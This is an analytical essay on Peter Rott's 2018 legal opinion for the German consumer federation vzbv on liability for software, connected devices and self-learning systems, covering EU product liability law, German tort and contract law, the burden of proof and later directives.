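# Peter Rott's 2018 report for the vzbv on liability for digital products

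## The report and the German liability law it examined

Peter Rott's *Rechtspolitischer Handlungsbedarf im Haftungsrecht, insbesondere für digitale Anwendungen* (2018; roughly, "The need for reform in liability law, especially for digital applications") is an 86-page legal opinion on who is liable when software, connected devices or self-learning systems harm consumers. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, vzbv) commissioned it and published it on 4 May 2018. Rott examines Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), the EU law that makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products regardless of fault, and the related German law. He makes ten recommendations, some for the EU legislator and some for the German one.

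### Commission and scope

Rott was professor of civil law, European private law and consumer law at the University of Kassel from 2014 to 2020 and has held a chair at the University of Oldenburg since November 2022, according to the latter's *Curriculum vitae*. He has written opinions for the European Commission, ministries and consumer organisations. The vzbv commissioned further opinions from him in 2023 and 2024, which are listed in the University of Oldenburg's *Veröffentlichungen* (publications).

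The European Commission's evaluation of the 1985 Directive, which was to cover software, robots and the "Internet of Things", prompted the 2018 opinion. The Commission published its results three days after Rott's text, in *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018). It called the Directive still "an adequate tool" but wanted to clarify basic concepts such as product, defect and damage. It had little evidence on digital harm. The external study behind the evaluation identified 798 product liability claims from 2000 to 2016, and only one court case about an emerging digital technology, a Bulgarian dispute over a data storage unit. Rott also had little evidence of digital harm. He works mainly from statutes, commentaries and older judgments about physical goods, and applies them to damage that he expects to occur.

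Rott gives several reasons why rules from 1985 are hard to apply to digital goods. Third parties often supply and maintain the software in a device, and devices act on one another over networks, so consumers can no longer tell whose contribution caused a failure. Updates alter a product long after the sale. Some systems keep learning in use, so by the time they cause harm they are no longer the same as when the consumer bought them. The harms he considers include injuries from faulty medical devices, lost data and stolen identities. A footnote cites an October 2017 *Spiegel Online* story about a spying attack through a robot vacuum cleaner.

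Unlike the Commission's evaluation, Rott's report covers national contract and tort law and the liability of service providers. Rott does not examine when consumers are liable to third parties for what their devices do, or how manufacturers settle losses with their suppliers. He also does not consider proposals to reduce manufacturers' liability for the sake of innovation. All ten of his recommendations strengthen the consumer's position.

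Rott also leaves aside the liability of vehicle keepers. Under the Road Traffic Act, people injured by a car can claim against its keeper and directly against the keeper's insurer, which he considers much easier than suing a manufacturer. If the software was faulty, the insurer may then try to recover its money from the manufacturer. He does not propose to extend keeper liability to the operators of other autonomous systems.

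### Routes to compensation in 2018

The German Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz) implements the 1985 Directive. German liability law also included contract law and two tort provisions of the Civil Code, sections 823(1) and 823(2).

| Route | Whom the consumer could sue | Fault | Losses that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Act | Manufacturer, importer, or a firm that put its own name on the product | Not necessary | Death, injury, and damage above €500 to privately used property |
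| Section 823(1) | Anyone in breach of a duty of care, including service providers | Necessary, though courts often presumed it | Harm to life, body, health, freedom, property or an "other right" |
| Section 823(2) with product safety law | Manufacturer, importer and, within limits, retailer | Necessary | As a rule only personal injury |
| Contract | The other party to the contract, usually a retailer | Usually necessary, but the law presumed it | Any loss, including lost data and purely financial loss |

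The doctrine of full harmonisation limited how far Germany could improve these routes alone. Under this doctrine, member states may neither exceed nor fall short of a directive on the points it governs. The Court of Justice of the EU has read the 1985 Directive this way since three judgments of April 2002. It rejected a French rule that allowed manufacturers two of the Directive's defences only if they had monitored their products after sale. The rule favoured consumers, but states may choose only among the options that the Directive itself offers.

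Article 13 of the Directive leaves a state's general contract and tort law untouched, along with special liability regimes that already existed when the Directive came in. A national rule that makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage from defective products falls outside this exception and competes with the Directive, even if the legislator has placed it in contract law. Rott applies this test to a proposal by the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst, who wanted manufacturers to be directly liable to consumers, much as sellers are. In his view, Germany could give consumers a direct claim to repair on that model but could not make manufacturers strictly liable for damage below €500.

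The Directive does not cover some matters. The Court has accepted national rules on damage to commercially used property and on a patient's right to information about a drug's side effects. In a case about a hospital bed that burned a patient during surgery, it also left states free to make service providers strictly liable. According to the European Commission, states may do so only if they do not limit producers' strict liability.

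Rott's programme therefore needs a change in EU law to shift the burden of proof for a product defect, but Germany can amend section 823 and the liability of sellers by itself.

### Section 823 and the duty to monitor products

Section 823(1) applies alongside the Product Liability Act because it depends on fault. Lawyers had long noted this coexistence without questioning it, a gap that Anne-Kathrin Müller's *Software als „Gegenstand“ der Produkthaftung* addresses. Section 823(1) is clearly better for a consumer with digital damage in two respects. It has no €500 threshold, and the claimant need not show that software is a "product", which was disputed under the Product Liability Act.

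The courts have also derived from section 823(1) a duty for manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale, which the Act does not impose. Manufacturers must actively look for information rather than wait to hear of accidents by chance. If a danger emerges, they must warn users or, if warnings are not enough, recall the product.

In its Honda judgment of 9 December 1986 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, extended this duty to combinations with other firms' goods. The case concerned a motorcycle with a handlebar fairing from another maker. The court distinguished several situations:

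- If the motorcycle cannot run without an accessory, or if the manufacturer has invited its use by drilling holes or fitting brackets, the manufacturer must check the accessory market even without a specific reason for concern. Where necessary it must recommend only parts that it has tested, restrict the use of others or warn against misuse.
- If riders commonly fit an accessory, the manufacturer must at least monitor how it works together with the motorcycle.
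- If there is concrete reason to fear that such an accessory is dangerous in combination with the motorcycle, the manufacturer may have to test it.

Rott applies this reasoning to hardware that runs third-party software and to programs that interact. A manufacturer that opens its system to outside apps would have to make sure that the combination does not harm the user, but it would not be liable for an app that is faulty in itself. He rejects the clause that the IT lawyer Gerald Spindler leaned towards, under which consumers would combine unauthorised software at their own risk. The analogy is plausible, but Rott supports it by citing commentators, not a judgment on software. A phone can run far more apps than a motorcycle has accessories, and it is hard to say how much testing a court would expect.

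Liability under section 823(1) requires fault, but once the claimant has established a design or manufacturing defect, the courts reverse the burden of proof. The manufacturer must then show that it neither breached its duties nor acted negligently, which manufacturers rarely manage to do. Rott concludes that a claim under section 823(1) is hardly more difficult than a strict liability claim under the Product Liability Act.

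The reversal of the burden of proof does not extend to the monitoring duty. The claimant must prove that publications or other users' experience gave the manufacturer reason to issue a warning. Rott finds this fair, since the evidence is not hidden inside the manufacturer's business, but only if courts expect a great deal of manufacturers. As a counterexample, he cites a 2015 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice did not consider it negligent that TÜV Rheinland, a leading certifier of medical devices, still did not know in 2008 of a warning the US Food and Drug Administration had issued in 2001.

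Causation remains the main obstacle. The claimant must prove that the manufacturer's conduct led to the injury, and German courts set a high standard. If several manufacturers may have caused the damage and the claimant cannot prove a causal breach by any of them, none of them is liable. This is likely when a device, an app and a network come from different firms.

German courts have disagreed on whether destroying data counts as damage to property. The Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe held in 1995 that destroying data on a storage medium does, but the Koblenz court held in 1996 that it does not, because data are not a "thing" under the Civil Code. Property in a storage medium is of little use to a consumer whose data are in someone else's cloud, so some scholars recognise a person's own data as an "other right". Rott thinks the prevailing opinion already protects data under section 823(1),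 but his eighth recommendation is to name them there expressly to remove the remaining doubt. From 9 December 2026, consumers will be able to claim for lost data under new product liability rules, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

Section 823(2) makes a person liable for breaching a statute that protects others, such as the Product Safety Act. The Act added little to section 823(1) because its safety requirements go no further than the duties under that section, it generally protects people and not their property, and it does not ease the burden of proof. It covers some additional defendants, but their duties are limited. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice required an importer of wallpaper-pasting machines from China only to examine them at the start of distribution and by random sampling afterwards. Recall duties usually arose only when an authority ordered a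 recall. For medical devices, certifiers could also be liable, which may matter if the manufacturer is insolvent. The claim against TÜV Rheinland failed, however, because the court found no breach.

### Contract and the robot mower

Contract law covers the widest range of losses, but it binds only the parties, and consumers seldom buy from the manufacturer. Rott illustrates the consequences with an example from the lawyer Andreas Rempe, in which a consumer buys a robot lawnmower that cuts down the rose bushes along with the grass.

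The first requirements of a claim against the retailer are met. The mower is defective because buyers do not expect a mower to cut down taller plants. The defect must have existed at delivery, but in a consumer sale the law presumed this if the defect appeared within six months. The buyer did not have to explain its technical cause. The retailer has also breached the contract by handing over a defective mower.

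Damages, however, require fault. The law presumes that the retailer was at fault, but the retailer can easily rebut this. Under case law dating back to the 1960s, a dealer who merely passes goods on has no duty to inspect them, so the retailer was not negligent if it had no reason to doubt the mower. The manufacturer may well have been careless, but its fault does not count as the retailer's, because the courts do not treat a manufacturer as someone the retailer uses to perform its contract. The buyer can therefore demand a working mower from the retailer, but not damages for the roses.

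A retailer's standard terms can exclude liability for property damage caused by slight negligence. The buyer could still claim against the manufacturer, but the Product Liability Act would help only if the roses were worth more than €500. For an ordinary flower bed, the buyer would have to rely on section 823(1) of the Civil Code.

The result depends heavily on the type of contract. If the consumer had rented the mower, the lessor would have been liable without fault for a defect that existed from the start, but standard terms can exclude that liability too.

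Rott's tenth recommendation is therefore to make contractual damages strict, so that sellers, lessors and service providers can no longer plead ignorance, and mandatory, so that standard terms cannot remove them. He points out that other member states and the UN sales convention already have strict liability. Mandatory rules would also prevent a business from avoiding liability by choosing foreign law in its terms. A shop would have to pay for defects it could not have found, but Rott answers that it could recover the money from its own supplier, as German sales law already allowed for other remedies. He spends only one sentence on this answer, having excluded relations within the supply chain from his study. The retailer would still bear the loss if the supplier were insolvent or out of reach.

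### Security updates and the 2019 directives

The 1985 Directive provides only for compensation after damage has occurred, so any duty to supply security updates, which may prevent damage, had to come from elsewhere. Section 823(1) was of limited use because a consumer could avoid the danger by no longer using an unsafe device, and on a strict view it required no more than a warning. Buyers could demand an update if the software was defective at delivery, but otherwise the courts recognised a right to free updates only if the contract provided for them. Rott concluded that the principle of good faith created only a duty to keep updates available, possibly for a fee.

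Rott's ninth recommendation is that both contract law and product safety law should expressly require manufacturers who learn of a security flaw to respond automatically, with an update first and a recall only as a fallback. In contract law, the duty should last for the product's usual lifetime. The EU was then negotiating a directive on digital content. The Commission's proposal of December 2015 contained no duty to update content that was free of defects when supplied, but by June 2017 the member states in the Council were moving towards one.

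In May 2019 the EU adopted Directive 2019/770 on digital content and digital services and Directive 2019/771 on the sale of goods. Germany's implementing rules apply to contracts from 1 January 2022. Sections 327f and 475b of the Civil Code now require the business that contracts with the consumer to provide the updates, including security updates, that keep a digital product or a device with digital elements in conformity with the contract. After a one-off purchase, the duty lasts as long as the consumer can reasonably expect. This is close to Rott's "usual lifetime", but it leaves the exact period to the courts. In most cases the business did not write the software and depends on the manufacturer for the updates.

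The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, requires manufacturers themselves to remedy vulnerabilities through security updates from December 2027, during a support period that is normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Aktiv ausgenutzte Schwachstellen* (2026). Under the new product liability rules, a manufacturer can also be liable for a missing security update as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

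The 2019 directives did not change the rules on damages. The Commission had proposed a claim for harm to the consumer's "digital environment". Rott found the proposal cryptic and preferred the Council's decision to delete it, because that left Germany free to write a better rule. Germany has not done so. Contractual damages for defective goods and digital products still generally depend on fault, and the Civil Code still does not include them among the rights that businesses cannot contract out of. The owner of a robot mower now has a right to updates, and the presumption that a defect existed at delivery lasts a year instead of six months. But a retailer who had no reason to suspect a defect still does not have to replace roses that the mower cuts down because of it.

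## Software, digital services and self-learning systems

The German Product Liability Act lets consumers claim compensation without proving fault only if a "product" has harmed them. Article 2 of the 1985 Directive defines a product as any movable, even one that is part of another movable or a building, and includes electricity, but it does not mention software. The courts had not settled whether software is a product by 2018, so Rott's first recommendation is to name software in Article 2, or at least in the German Act.

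### Software as a product

There was no dispute that a fridge, a self-driving car or a contact lens for diabetics remains a movable when software controls it. A house is not a movable, so the developer of a "smart home" falls outside the Directive, but the components that make the house smart remain products after installation. The manufacturer of a finished device is liable for the whole device, including a supplier's software, and the supplier of faulty software is also liable as the maker of a component. Rott treats software added to the device later as a separate product. For that software, the device's manufacturer is liable only if the device lacked the protection against outside software that the state of science and technology required.

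Lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own counted as a movable, even when it was supplied on a disc or a USB stick. On the narrow view, the disc is the movable and is not defective, because the fault lies in the information on it, which has no physical existence. Likewise, when a guidebook describes a poisonous mushroom as edible, the paper and binding are sound and only the content is wrong. The wording favours this view, since a "movable" is ordinarily a physical thing, and the drafters named electricity expressly when they wanted to go further. The narrow view also limits strict liability, which might otherwise require authors and publishers to pay for every harmful error in print.

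Rott replies that the mushroom guide harms people only through their own decision to eat the mushroom, whereas control software acts on a device directly, without anyone's judgement in between. Wrong information can also already make a manufacturer liable, for example in a product's instructions. His main argument, however, is about consumer protection. It makes no difference to a driver whether the brakes fail because of the metal or the code, and if product liability covered only the metal, an injured driver would have to prove which had failed. The European Commission had taken the same view of software in 1989, in an answer to a member of the European Parliament, and so had most authors in other member states.

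The brake example does not show that a program sold separately is a product, because brake software is part of a car, and nobody doubted that a car is a product. For separate programs, Rott also needs the point that the Directive's text does not distinguish between an object and the information stored on it.

Downloads involve no handover of a physical object, which makes the narrow view more attractive. Even BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, appeared to hold it in 2017. Rott answers that a downloaded program also ends up on a storage medium, so a physical copy exists after the transfer. He reads "movable" as meant to exclude land and buildings, and argues that, as a term of EU law, it does not depend on the German Civil Code's definition of a "thing". He draws the line between products and services instead. The Directive's preamble refers to a fair distribution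 of the risks of modern technical production, and he sees no reason to exclude a new technology from that aim.

Updates are products for the same reason, including those that a device downloads from the cloud by itself. Free updates are covered too. The Directive exempts non-commercial production, but whether production is commercial depends on the manufacturer's activity as a whole. A company therefore remains liable when it gives away updates for a product it has sold, or releases open-source software alongside its ordinary business.

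A few authors wanted to exclude custom software, apparently by analogy with contract law. Rott rejects this because the Directive does not distinguish between mass-produced and one-off items. The European Parliament unsuccessfully proposed such a limit in 1979.

### Software on a provider's servers

With software as a service, the software runs on the provider's servers and the consumer never receives a copy. Most lawyers placed this outside the Directive. Rott agrees that the provider supplies a service, but points out that it uses a product to do so. He relies on the Court of Justice of the European Communities' judgment in *Veedfald* (2001), which concerned a ruined kidney.

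Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark in November 1990. The hospital flushed the kidney with a fluid to prepare it. Because the fluid was defective, an artery became blocked and the kidney was unusable. Another hospital's dispensary had made the fluid, and the same public authority owned both hospitals. The authority refused to pay. It argued that nobody had put the fluid into circulation, because it had never left the hospitals' "sphere of control", and that publicly funded hospitals do not manufacture for an economic purpose. Together with the Danish government, it also argued that the Directive did not cover products used in the course of a service. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, considered the Directive inapplicable.

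The Court rejected all of these arguments. The case concerned a defective product used in a service, not a defect in the service itself. Because patients have to enter the hospital's sphere of control to receive treatment, it did not matter that the fluid had never left that sphere, or whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it. Public funding did not make the manufacture a charitable activity. Agence Europe (2001) reported that some experts called the ruling "revolutionary", although it did not make hospitals liable for their services in general.

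Rott applies the ruling to software. He compares a company that writes a program and runs it for its customers to a hospital that makes its own fluid, because each has manufactured a product that harms someone who never possessed it. If the company bought the program, the firm that wrote it is liable instead. This would cover software that an outside firm uses to control appliances in a consumer's home. To remove any doubt, he wants Article 2 to state that software remains a product when a third party uses it.

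The judgment rules out the objection that the consumer never possesses the software, but not the objection that software is intangible, because the fluid was a physical substance and nobody denied that it was a movable. Rott's conclusion therefore still depends on his reading of Article 2, and his view of software on servers appears to conflict with the Munich Commentary, a standard work on the Civil Code.

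Rott also argues that if the courts decide software is not a product, the Directive does not govern liability for it, just as it does not govern liability for services, so full harmonisation does not stop Germany from legislating. The statement in the Directive's preamble that harmonisation "cannot be total at the present stage", quoted in an Advocate General's opinion on BAILII, supports a limited view of the Directive's reach. A German clause naming software would therefore be lawful either way, as a clarification if software is a product and as a permissible extension if it is not.

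This works well for a clause that brings software under the existing rules, but it is a less safe basis for stricter ones. If the EU Court later held that software is a product after all, the Directive would apply, and Germany would have to give up any rules that went beyond it.

### Strict liability for digital service providers

Even after Veedfald, a consumer who relies on product liability must show that the software was defective. Suppose a firm controls a home's heating remotely and the pipes freeze and burst. The consumer can see the damage but not whether the software failed or an employee entered the wrong setting. The manufacturer would be strictly liable for a software error, but if an employee made the mistake, the consumer would have to sue the firm under fault-based rules.

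Rott's second recommendation is therefore to make the service provider strictly liable too. The consumer could then sue the provider in either case, and the provider could recover the compensation from the manufacturer if the software was defective. The proposal concerns businesses that supply a digital function as a service, not everyone who operates an autonomous system.

The German summary of Rott's report proposes introducing liability for digital services only "punktuell" (selectively), while the English summary calls for strict liability of "the provider of digital services" without any such limit. Page 19 of the report resolves most of the difference. There Rott calls for strict liability for services, at EU or national level, and suggests confining it to software so that a debate about services in general does not block it. He was thinking of the directive on liability for services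 that the Commission proposed in 1990 and formally withdrew in 1994. "Punktuell" most plausibly means that the rule would cover digital services but not other services, rather than only some digital services. On that reading, the English summary gives the correct scope but omits the tactical reason for it.

The EU Court's ruling on the patient burned by a heated mattress during surgery allows Germany to adopt such a rule by itself. However, the proposal is only a sketch. Rott's closing list of amendments includes a draft sentence on the burden of proof but no provision on this rule. He does not define when a digital service is defective, so it is unclear, for instance, whether a provider would have to pay only if its system sent a wrong command or also if an outage disabled a burglar alarm. Like the retailer under his tenth recommendation, a small provider would bear the loss if the manufacturer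 became insolvent.

### Defects in software and autonomous systems

Under Article 6 of the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Relevant circumstances include its presentation, the use the manufacturer could reasonably expect, and when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The test concerns the product, so it does not matter whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably. Rott considers this definition open enough for digital goods and does not propose to change it.

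Rott classes nearly all software malfunctions as design defects, because programming is part of the design. Only an error in copying the program onto a medium would be a manufacturing defect. He insists that software, even if it is free, must work and above all be safe from the day it reaches the market. In 1986, one author had suggested instead that users expect software to contain errors, so an ordinary bug would not disappoint any legitimate expectation. Another suspected the industry of trying to lower expectations in this way. Rott also says software must withstand viruses and outside attacks. Compliance with technical standards such as the German DIN norms is only a minimum and does not rule out a defect.

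Safe behaviour is harder to define for an autonomous system. Rott starts from human duties, so a self-driving car that breaks the traffic rules is defective. But people build autonomous systems to do better than humans, so he concludes that correct human conduct can only be the minimum standard. This minimum is already demanding, because it is based on what the law requires of drivers, not on how they drive on average. A manufacturer could hardly excuse a car that ran a red light by showing that its cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. Rott does not say how far above the minimum the standard lies, so a court would still have to decide whether a car is defective if it drives as well as a careful human but hits a pedestrian whom a better system would have detected.

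### Self-learning systems

Article 7(b) of the Directive frees manufacturers from liability for defects that probably did not exist when they put the product into circulation. Self-learning systems seem an obvious case for this defence. If a household robot learns dangerous behaviour from its owner after a year, the manufacturer can argue that the robot was harmless when delivered.

Rott argues that a self-learning system that learns something dangerous was already defective when it was first sold. He looks at which errors the system was able to learn when it was released, because its programming already determined its later development in outline, even if nobody could predict the details. Users are entitled to expect the manufacturer to prevent it from learning anything dangerous. Manufacturers must design any product to withstand foreseeable misuse, so a learning system must not learn from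 such misuse, or from faults in other devices and programs with which it interacts. The manufacturer escapes liability only if the user does something unforeseeable with the product or deliberately uses it for the wrong purpose.

Wendt and Oberländer argued in 2016 that, under fault-based liability, a manufacturer is responsible only for errors it can prevent, and that it cannot prevent learning it could not foresee. Rott replies that a manufacturer already breaches its duty by releasing a system whose learning it cannot control. Under German tort law, foreseeability also depends on the knowledge objectively available, so a manufacturer cannot plead its own ignorance.

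The Product Liability Act allows the same objection as the development-risk defence. Article 7(e) of the Directive exempts manufacturers that can prove that, when they put the product into circulation, the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect. German courts apply the defence only to design defects, but most software errors are design defects, so software manufacturers can invoke it. They rarely have much chance of success. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts, whatever the usual practice in the industry, as long as that knowledge was accessible. The Advocate General's example of inaccessible knowledge was a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region. Once someone has published a finding about a risk, manufacturers can no longer call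 the risk unknown, even if most scientists do not accept the finding.

Rott accepts that some of what a system learns may be unforeseeable. But he thinks the defence does not allow manufacturers to release immature products whose effects they cannot assess, and that a lack of experience with learning systems does not help them. In a footnote, he cites the view that self-driving cars need several hundred million kilometres of test driving.

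The disagreement depends on what counts as the defect. The defence could succeed if the defect is the particular dangerous behaviour, which may have been impossible to discover, but it must fail if the defect is the general ability to learn dangerous behaviour, which everyone knew about. Rott takes the second view. His argument is convincing for a manufacturer that set no limits on learning or barely tested its system, but less convincing for one that restricted the learning, used the best available tests and still missed something. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would leave the defence almost no role for learning systems. It would also be difficult to confine to them, since new drugs reach patients before anyone knows all their side effects. Rott objects to products released without "sufficient" knowledge of their future behaviour, which leaves the defence some role, but the courts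 would have to decide how much is sufficient.

### Consumer data and 3D printing

Article 9 covers damage to privately used property other than the defective product itself. A fridge and its built-in software count as one item, so the Act does not compensate the owner for a fridge destroyed by its own software. A program that the consumer installs later is a separate item, so the program's manufacturer is liable if it damages the computer. Rott supports this with a 2009 judgment from Stuttgart about a faulty valve that was fitted in an existing house and caused water damage there. He also treats the loss of data wiped by the program as compensable.

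Rott's fourth recommendation is to name data in Article 9. If software is a movable under Article 2, he argues, then other software must be an "item of property" under Article 9. Liability would then extend to files deleted by a virus that does not harm the disk, and to data stored in a cloud. Compensation would normally cover the cost of restoring the data. If they cannot be restored, the consumer would receive their value, which is hard to determine for family photographs. Many losses of private data would in any case fall below the €500 threshold.

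The parallel with Article 2 works well for programs but is weaker for photographs and letters, which do not control anything and resemble the contents of a book more than the software in a brake. It is also doubtful whether Germany could protect data under the Act if the EU did nothing. Rott believes that it could, but his reason concerns only software as a product, and elsewhere he reports the prevailing view that Article 9 is exhaustive. In Veedfald, the Court of Justice likewise held that the Directive lists the possible heads of damage exhaustively, but it left their precise content to national legislatures. A German definition of property that included data might therefore be permissible.

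Consumers who use 3D printers may themselves become manufacturers. In a survey by the industry association Bitkom, 5% of Germans had printed something on their own 3D printer. Rott does not regard people as manufacturers if they print an object for their own use with the software and material intended for it, just as nobody becomes a manufacturer by assembling a shelf from a kit. The makers of the software, the printer and the material remain liable. Even if the consumer counted as a manufacturer, the Directive's exemptions would apply, because the consumer has neither put the object into circulation nor made it for an economic purpose. But someone who prints a small series for sale is strictly liable to anyone the objects injure, and can seek reimbursement from the maker of a faulty input. A shop that prints a customer's file is probably a service provider and so outside the Directive. An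 injured customer would then have a claim against the makers of the software, the printer or the material.

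## Proving a defect, and the limits on compensation

Even under strict liability, Article 4 of the 1985 Directive requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. Rott sees proving the defect as the main difficulty for digital products.

Article 4 fixes the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains unclear, so member states cannot reverse it. They keep some freedom over the standard of proof, which is how convinced a court must be that a fact is true, and over the kinds of evidence that courts accept.

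### What German courts required

Under the German Code of Civil Procedure, an allegation is proven only if the judge considers it "true". The Federal Court of Justice held in its 1970 Anastasia judgment that this requires a degree of certainty that silences doubt without completely excluding it. Mere probability is not enough. In an English civil court, by contrast, a claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not. A consumer who can show a 60% probability that software caused an accident would therefore win in England and lose in Germany.

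German courts relax this standard when events follow a typical pattern, for example when many users of a product suffer the same damage. Rott expects this will rarely help with digital products, because new faults and new sequences of events keep appearing.

Claimants do not always have to identify the technical fault. In 2007 the Regional Court of Verden held that a dehumidifier that had caught fire was defective, although experts could no longer find the cause. Rott argues that EU law requires this approach, and relies on a sales law case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Froukje Faber v Autobedrijf Hazet Ochten BV* (2015). Faber had bought a used car from a Dutch garage in May 2008. Four months later it caught fire while she was driving and burned out. She claimed €10,828.55 for the car and the belongings in it, but the car was scrapped before her experts could examine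 it.

According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, the Court held that a buyer must prove that the goods do not conform to the contract and that the problem appeared within six months of delivery, but not what caused it. The problem is then presumed to have existed at delivery because, in the Court's words as quoted by Courthouse News, it is "well-nigh impossible for consumers" to prove this.

Rott concludes that victims of a defective product must show a malfunction and explain that they did not cause it, but need not describe the technical process behind it. With software, they would have to show that the program caused the damage, but not identify the flaw in the code. The 1985 Directive lacks sales law's six-month presumption, but it already makes the manufacturer prove that a defect arose only after the product entered circulation, so the comparison is reasonable.

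The Faber ruling is less useful for connected devices, because it concerned a single product, a car, from a single seller. Rott accepts that consumers must prove which product was defective if the products come from different manufacturers. If one manufacturer supplied and connected them all, he would require consumers to show only that one of the products must have been defective.

### Circumstantial evidence

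Among EU judgments, Rott relies most on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD and Others* (2017). A Frenchman, Mr W, received a hepatitis B vaccine between late 1998 and mid-1999. He developed symptoms in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis in November 2000. He and his family sued the manufacturer in 2006. The Paris Court of Appeal dismissed the claim because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. The family pointed instead to his previous good health, the absence of the disease among his relatives and the short time between vaccination and illness.

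The Court held that national judges may infer both a defect and causation from such circumstances if the evidence is serious, specific and consistent. If judges accepted only medical proof, claims would be impossible wherever research neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. But the claimant still bears the burden of proof, and a defect must be the most plausible explanation after the judges have considered the manufacturer's evidence. States also may not prescribe a set of facts that automatically proves causation. The Court left the French courts to decide Mr W's case.

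Rott applies the ruling to digital products because the Court based it on the general principle that national procedure must not make EU rights excessively difficult to exercise. He also cites Advocate General Michal Bobek, who considered that rules of evidence may differ between products and may compensate for what consumers cannot know. Rott therefore concludes that German courts would breach EU law if they demanded full conviction in every product liability case.

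That conclusion goes further than the judgment. The Court objected to rules that exclude circumstantial evidence, and German judges are free to consider such evidence. The Court did not say how convinced judges must be, and its wording, "a sufficiently high degree of probability", is compatible with a strict standard. The case also differs from a software failure. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that numerous studies had found no link between the vaccine and multiple sclerosis, so the claimant's difficulty was a lack of scientific evidence. When a device fails, someone with the code and the data could often find the cause, but the manufacturer has them and the consumer does not. Bobek's argument about unequal information therefore supports Rott better than the ruling does.

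### Reversing the burden of proof

In his third recommendation, Rott would prefer the EU to amend Article 4 so that the manufacturer of a digital product must prove that the product was safe when it entered circulation. He drafts a one-sentence amendment to do this. If the EU refuses, he wants it to leave Article 4 alone, because the Court's case law already allows member states to ease the claimant's burden of proof without reversing it.

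Rott's model is the Commission's 2015 proposal for a directive on digital content, which required the supplier to prove that the content conformed to the contract. The proposal set no time limit on this burden because digital content does not wear out, and Rott thinks the same reasoning applies to product liability. He knew that the member states in the Council were moving towards a one-year limit, so his closing recommendations mention a period "still to be determined".

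The EU adopted a more limited rule in Article 12 of Directive 2019/770. After a one-off supply, such as the sale of a program, the trader bears the burden of proof only for problems that appear within a year. For a continuous service, the trader bears it for the whole contract period. Traders do not bear the burden if they show that the consumer's hardware, software or network was incompatible and had clearly explained the technical requirements before the contract. Consumers must help find out whether their equipment caused the problem, and if they refuse, the burden can return to them.

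The adopted rule confirms that the EU was willing to put the burden of proof on the business, but it is a weaker precedent than the proposal. Under the 1985 Directive manufacturers can be liable for ten years, so a one-year reversal would cover only a small part of that time. The exception for the consumer's own equipment would matter most in a connected home, where each firm is likely to blame the others' products.

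Rott's argument about wear is also not enough to justify reversing the burden of proving a defect. Wear is relevant to when a defect arose, and manufacturers already had to prove that it arose later, but Article 4 concerns whether there was a defect at all. Updates and learning can also change software after sale, so it is not always as stable as Rott assumes. A better reason for a reversal, also given in the preamble to Directive 2019/770, is that the business knows more about its product. But the remedies under that Directive are mainly repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, whereas a manufacturer may have to pay for serious injuries, including to people who never bought the product. In the 2024 Directive, the EU left the burden with the claimant and added presumptions and duties to disclose evidence.

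### A lower standard of proof and a duty to keep logs

As a fallback, Rott wants Germany to lower the standard of proof. Claimants would only have to show it was more likely than not that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. He notes that people harmed by vaccines in Germany can claim state benefits if a causal link is probable, which according to the Federal Social Court means that the case for the link is clearly stronger than the case against it. He adds that lawyers were also discussing a lower standard for causation in medical treatment.

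Rott himself raises the objection that events in a computer network should be easier to trace than the effects of a vaccine on the body. He answers only that everyday experience with IT specialists suggests otherwise, and cites no cases in which experts failed to trace a fault.

Rott combines the lower standard with a duty on manufacturers to record what happens in their own part of a system. In *CA Consumer Finance* (2014), the Court of Justice considered who must prove that a lender had given borrowers the required information and checked their creditworthiness. The lender had not produced the records. The Court held that the burden could not lie with the borrowers, who had no means of proving what the lender had failed to do.

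The Federal Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 1996 about a contractor who installed a backup program without checking that it worked. The customer lost data, and nobody could establish when the fault had arisen. The court made the contractor prove that it had arisen later, and compared him to doctors who fail to record findings and to a mineral water producer that kept no records of its bottle checks. Since June 2017 the Road Traffic Act has also required highly automated cars to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs.

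Spindler objected in 2004 that a duty to preserve evidence makes no sense for standard software. An exploding bottle destroys the evidence, but identical copies of a program remain available for testing. Rott answers that manufacturers should still document processes that happen only within their own sphere, because claimants cannot otherwise prove anything about them. This does not refute Spindler where a bug appears in every copy, but it is more convincing for connected and self-learning systems, because a fresh copy does not show which commands a device received on the night of an accident or what the device had learned by then.

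Rott's report is unclear about what happens when logs are missing. According to his summary, the burden of proof shifts to the manufacturer. In the body of the report, he mentions only a secondary duty to explain, under which the manufacturer must produce the logs to answer the claimant's allegation. If a manufacturer gives no adequate answer, a German court treats the allegation as admitted, so the two rules often lead to the same result. They differ if the manufacturer has no logs but offers another plausible explanation. The claimant must then still prove the defect if the manufacturer only has a duty to explain, whereas the manufacturer must disprove it if the burden of proof has shifted.

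Rott thinks Germany could introduce logging duties by itself, since manufacturers can protect their position by keeping records. The weaker version is safer, because Article 4 expressly puts the burden of proof on the claimant, and *CA Consumer Finance* concerned a lender's own legal duties, not the condition of a product. Logging also has drawbacks. In a submission published by the Bundestag, a business group complained that the later product liability bill would force firms to keep elaborate documentation to protect themselves against attempts to pry into their affairs. Logs from a home would also record its residents' habits, but Rott mentions data protection here only in a footnote about cars.

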